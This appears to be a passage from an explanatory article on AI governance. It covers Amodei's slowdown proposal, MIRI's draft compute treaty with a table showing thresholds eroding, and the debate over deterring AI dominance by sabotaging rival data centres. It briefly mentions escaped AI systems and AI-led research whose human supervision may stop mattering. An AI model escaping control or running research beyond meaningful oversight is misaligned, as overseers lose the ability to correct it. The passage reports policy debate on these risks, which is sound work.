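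Amodei's plan may not get the votes it needs. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, could veto a bill. States can act sooner, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that they may exceed, according to Lotz. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that recent state laws, which mainly require companies to publish their safety practices, were no longer enough. California could probably do the most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there.

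### Do the leaders gain from a slowdown?

If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays in front for longer. When scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 14 points a year, a follower five points behind needs about four months to reach the leader's current level. If everyone's progress halves, the follower needs almost nine months, and the leader has twice as long to sell a product that nobody else can match. Amodei presents this as an advantage of his plan, which he says would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

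Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company already follows the testing and auditing practices it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own rules, however good its leaders' intentions. He says the Federal Trade Commission could use existing law much more aggressively to hold AI companies liable for harm.

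A rule can be good even if it suits the company that proposes it. The waiting period would also bind the leader first. While the leader held back its newest model, a trailing company could keep using older, weaker models for research and might catch up a little. But the details could easily favour a leader, which could ask for a capability threshold just above its own best model or for tests too expensive for smaller rivals. That risk is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the details, but not to reject a slowdown.

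### From a hotline to a treaty

American rules would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Tighter chip controls might lengthen it somewhat, but a longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

The United States and China have made only small agreements so far. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Trump administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might prevent one side from mistaking an escaped system for an attack, but it doesn't restrain anyone.

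Amodei suggests three further levels of agreement, in order of difficulty. Countries could ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could test models for such dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. He compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, as ABC News reports. The AI limit would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos, but inspectors would need access to each country's most secret laboratories to check AI research.

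The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed in 2022. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI. If a country refused to join and kept developing AI, members could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to disabling its hardware.

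Better algorithms would make such a treaty harder to enforce every year. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty can safely exempt small clusters at first. The table assumes that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
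|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 21 months |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²² | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 10 days |

After five years, anyone could match the originally banned training run in ten days on chips that the treaty does not monitor. A model of that size would still be weaker than many that people already use, so the treaty would have lost only a safety margin. But members would have to keep lowering both limits, which would eventually cover ordinary computers.

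MIRI's ban on research is meant to slow this decline. If it cut algorithmic progress to a third of its present speed, it would take 15 years to reach the position in the last row. Inspectors would find research harder to detect than chips, because a few researchers could work on algorithms in an ordinary office. But researchers usually need many chips to learn which ideas work on a large scale, so limits on chips should slow the research too.

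### The threat of sabotage

Rival countries may not trust each other enough to sign an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on fear instead. If one country seemed close to dominating through AI, the others would sabotage its project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Each country would expect this and so would not try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation fairly well, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it safer, they recommend that countries state clearly what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

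Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can retaliate afterwards, but if it fears a rival's AI, it has to strike before the project succeeds, based on a guess about how close the project is.

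That guess could easily be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies might miss a breakthrough or raise a false alarm. They are more likely to miss one that happens quickly. If spies have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any month, they will find a project that lasts a year about 72% of the time, but one that lasts three months only 27% of the time. As AI speeds up AI research, rivals would have less time to notice a project.

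Sabotage may also strengthen the resolve of the country that suffers it. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi programme into a secret and determined effort to build a bomb. A government that lost a data centre to sabotage might likewise hide the next one underground and take fewer precautions in its hurry.

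Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that nuclear rivals also lived with unclear limits, and proposed fully automated AI research as the line no country should cross. This would be clearer than a line at "dominance", but developers are approaching it gradually. Claude already leads a growing share of Anthropic's research under human supervision, and a foreign government would struggle to tell from outside when the supervision had stopped mattering. That government might ask to send inspectors instead, and a country that feared being bombed by mistake would have good reason to admit them.
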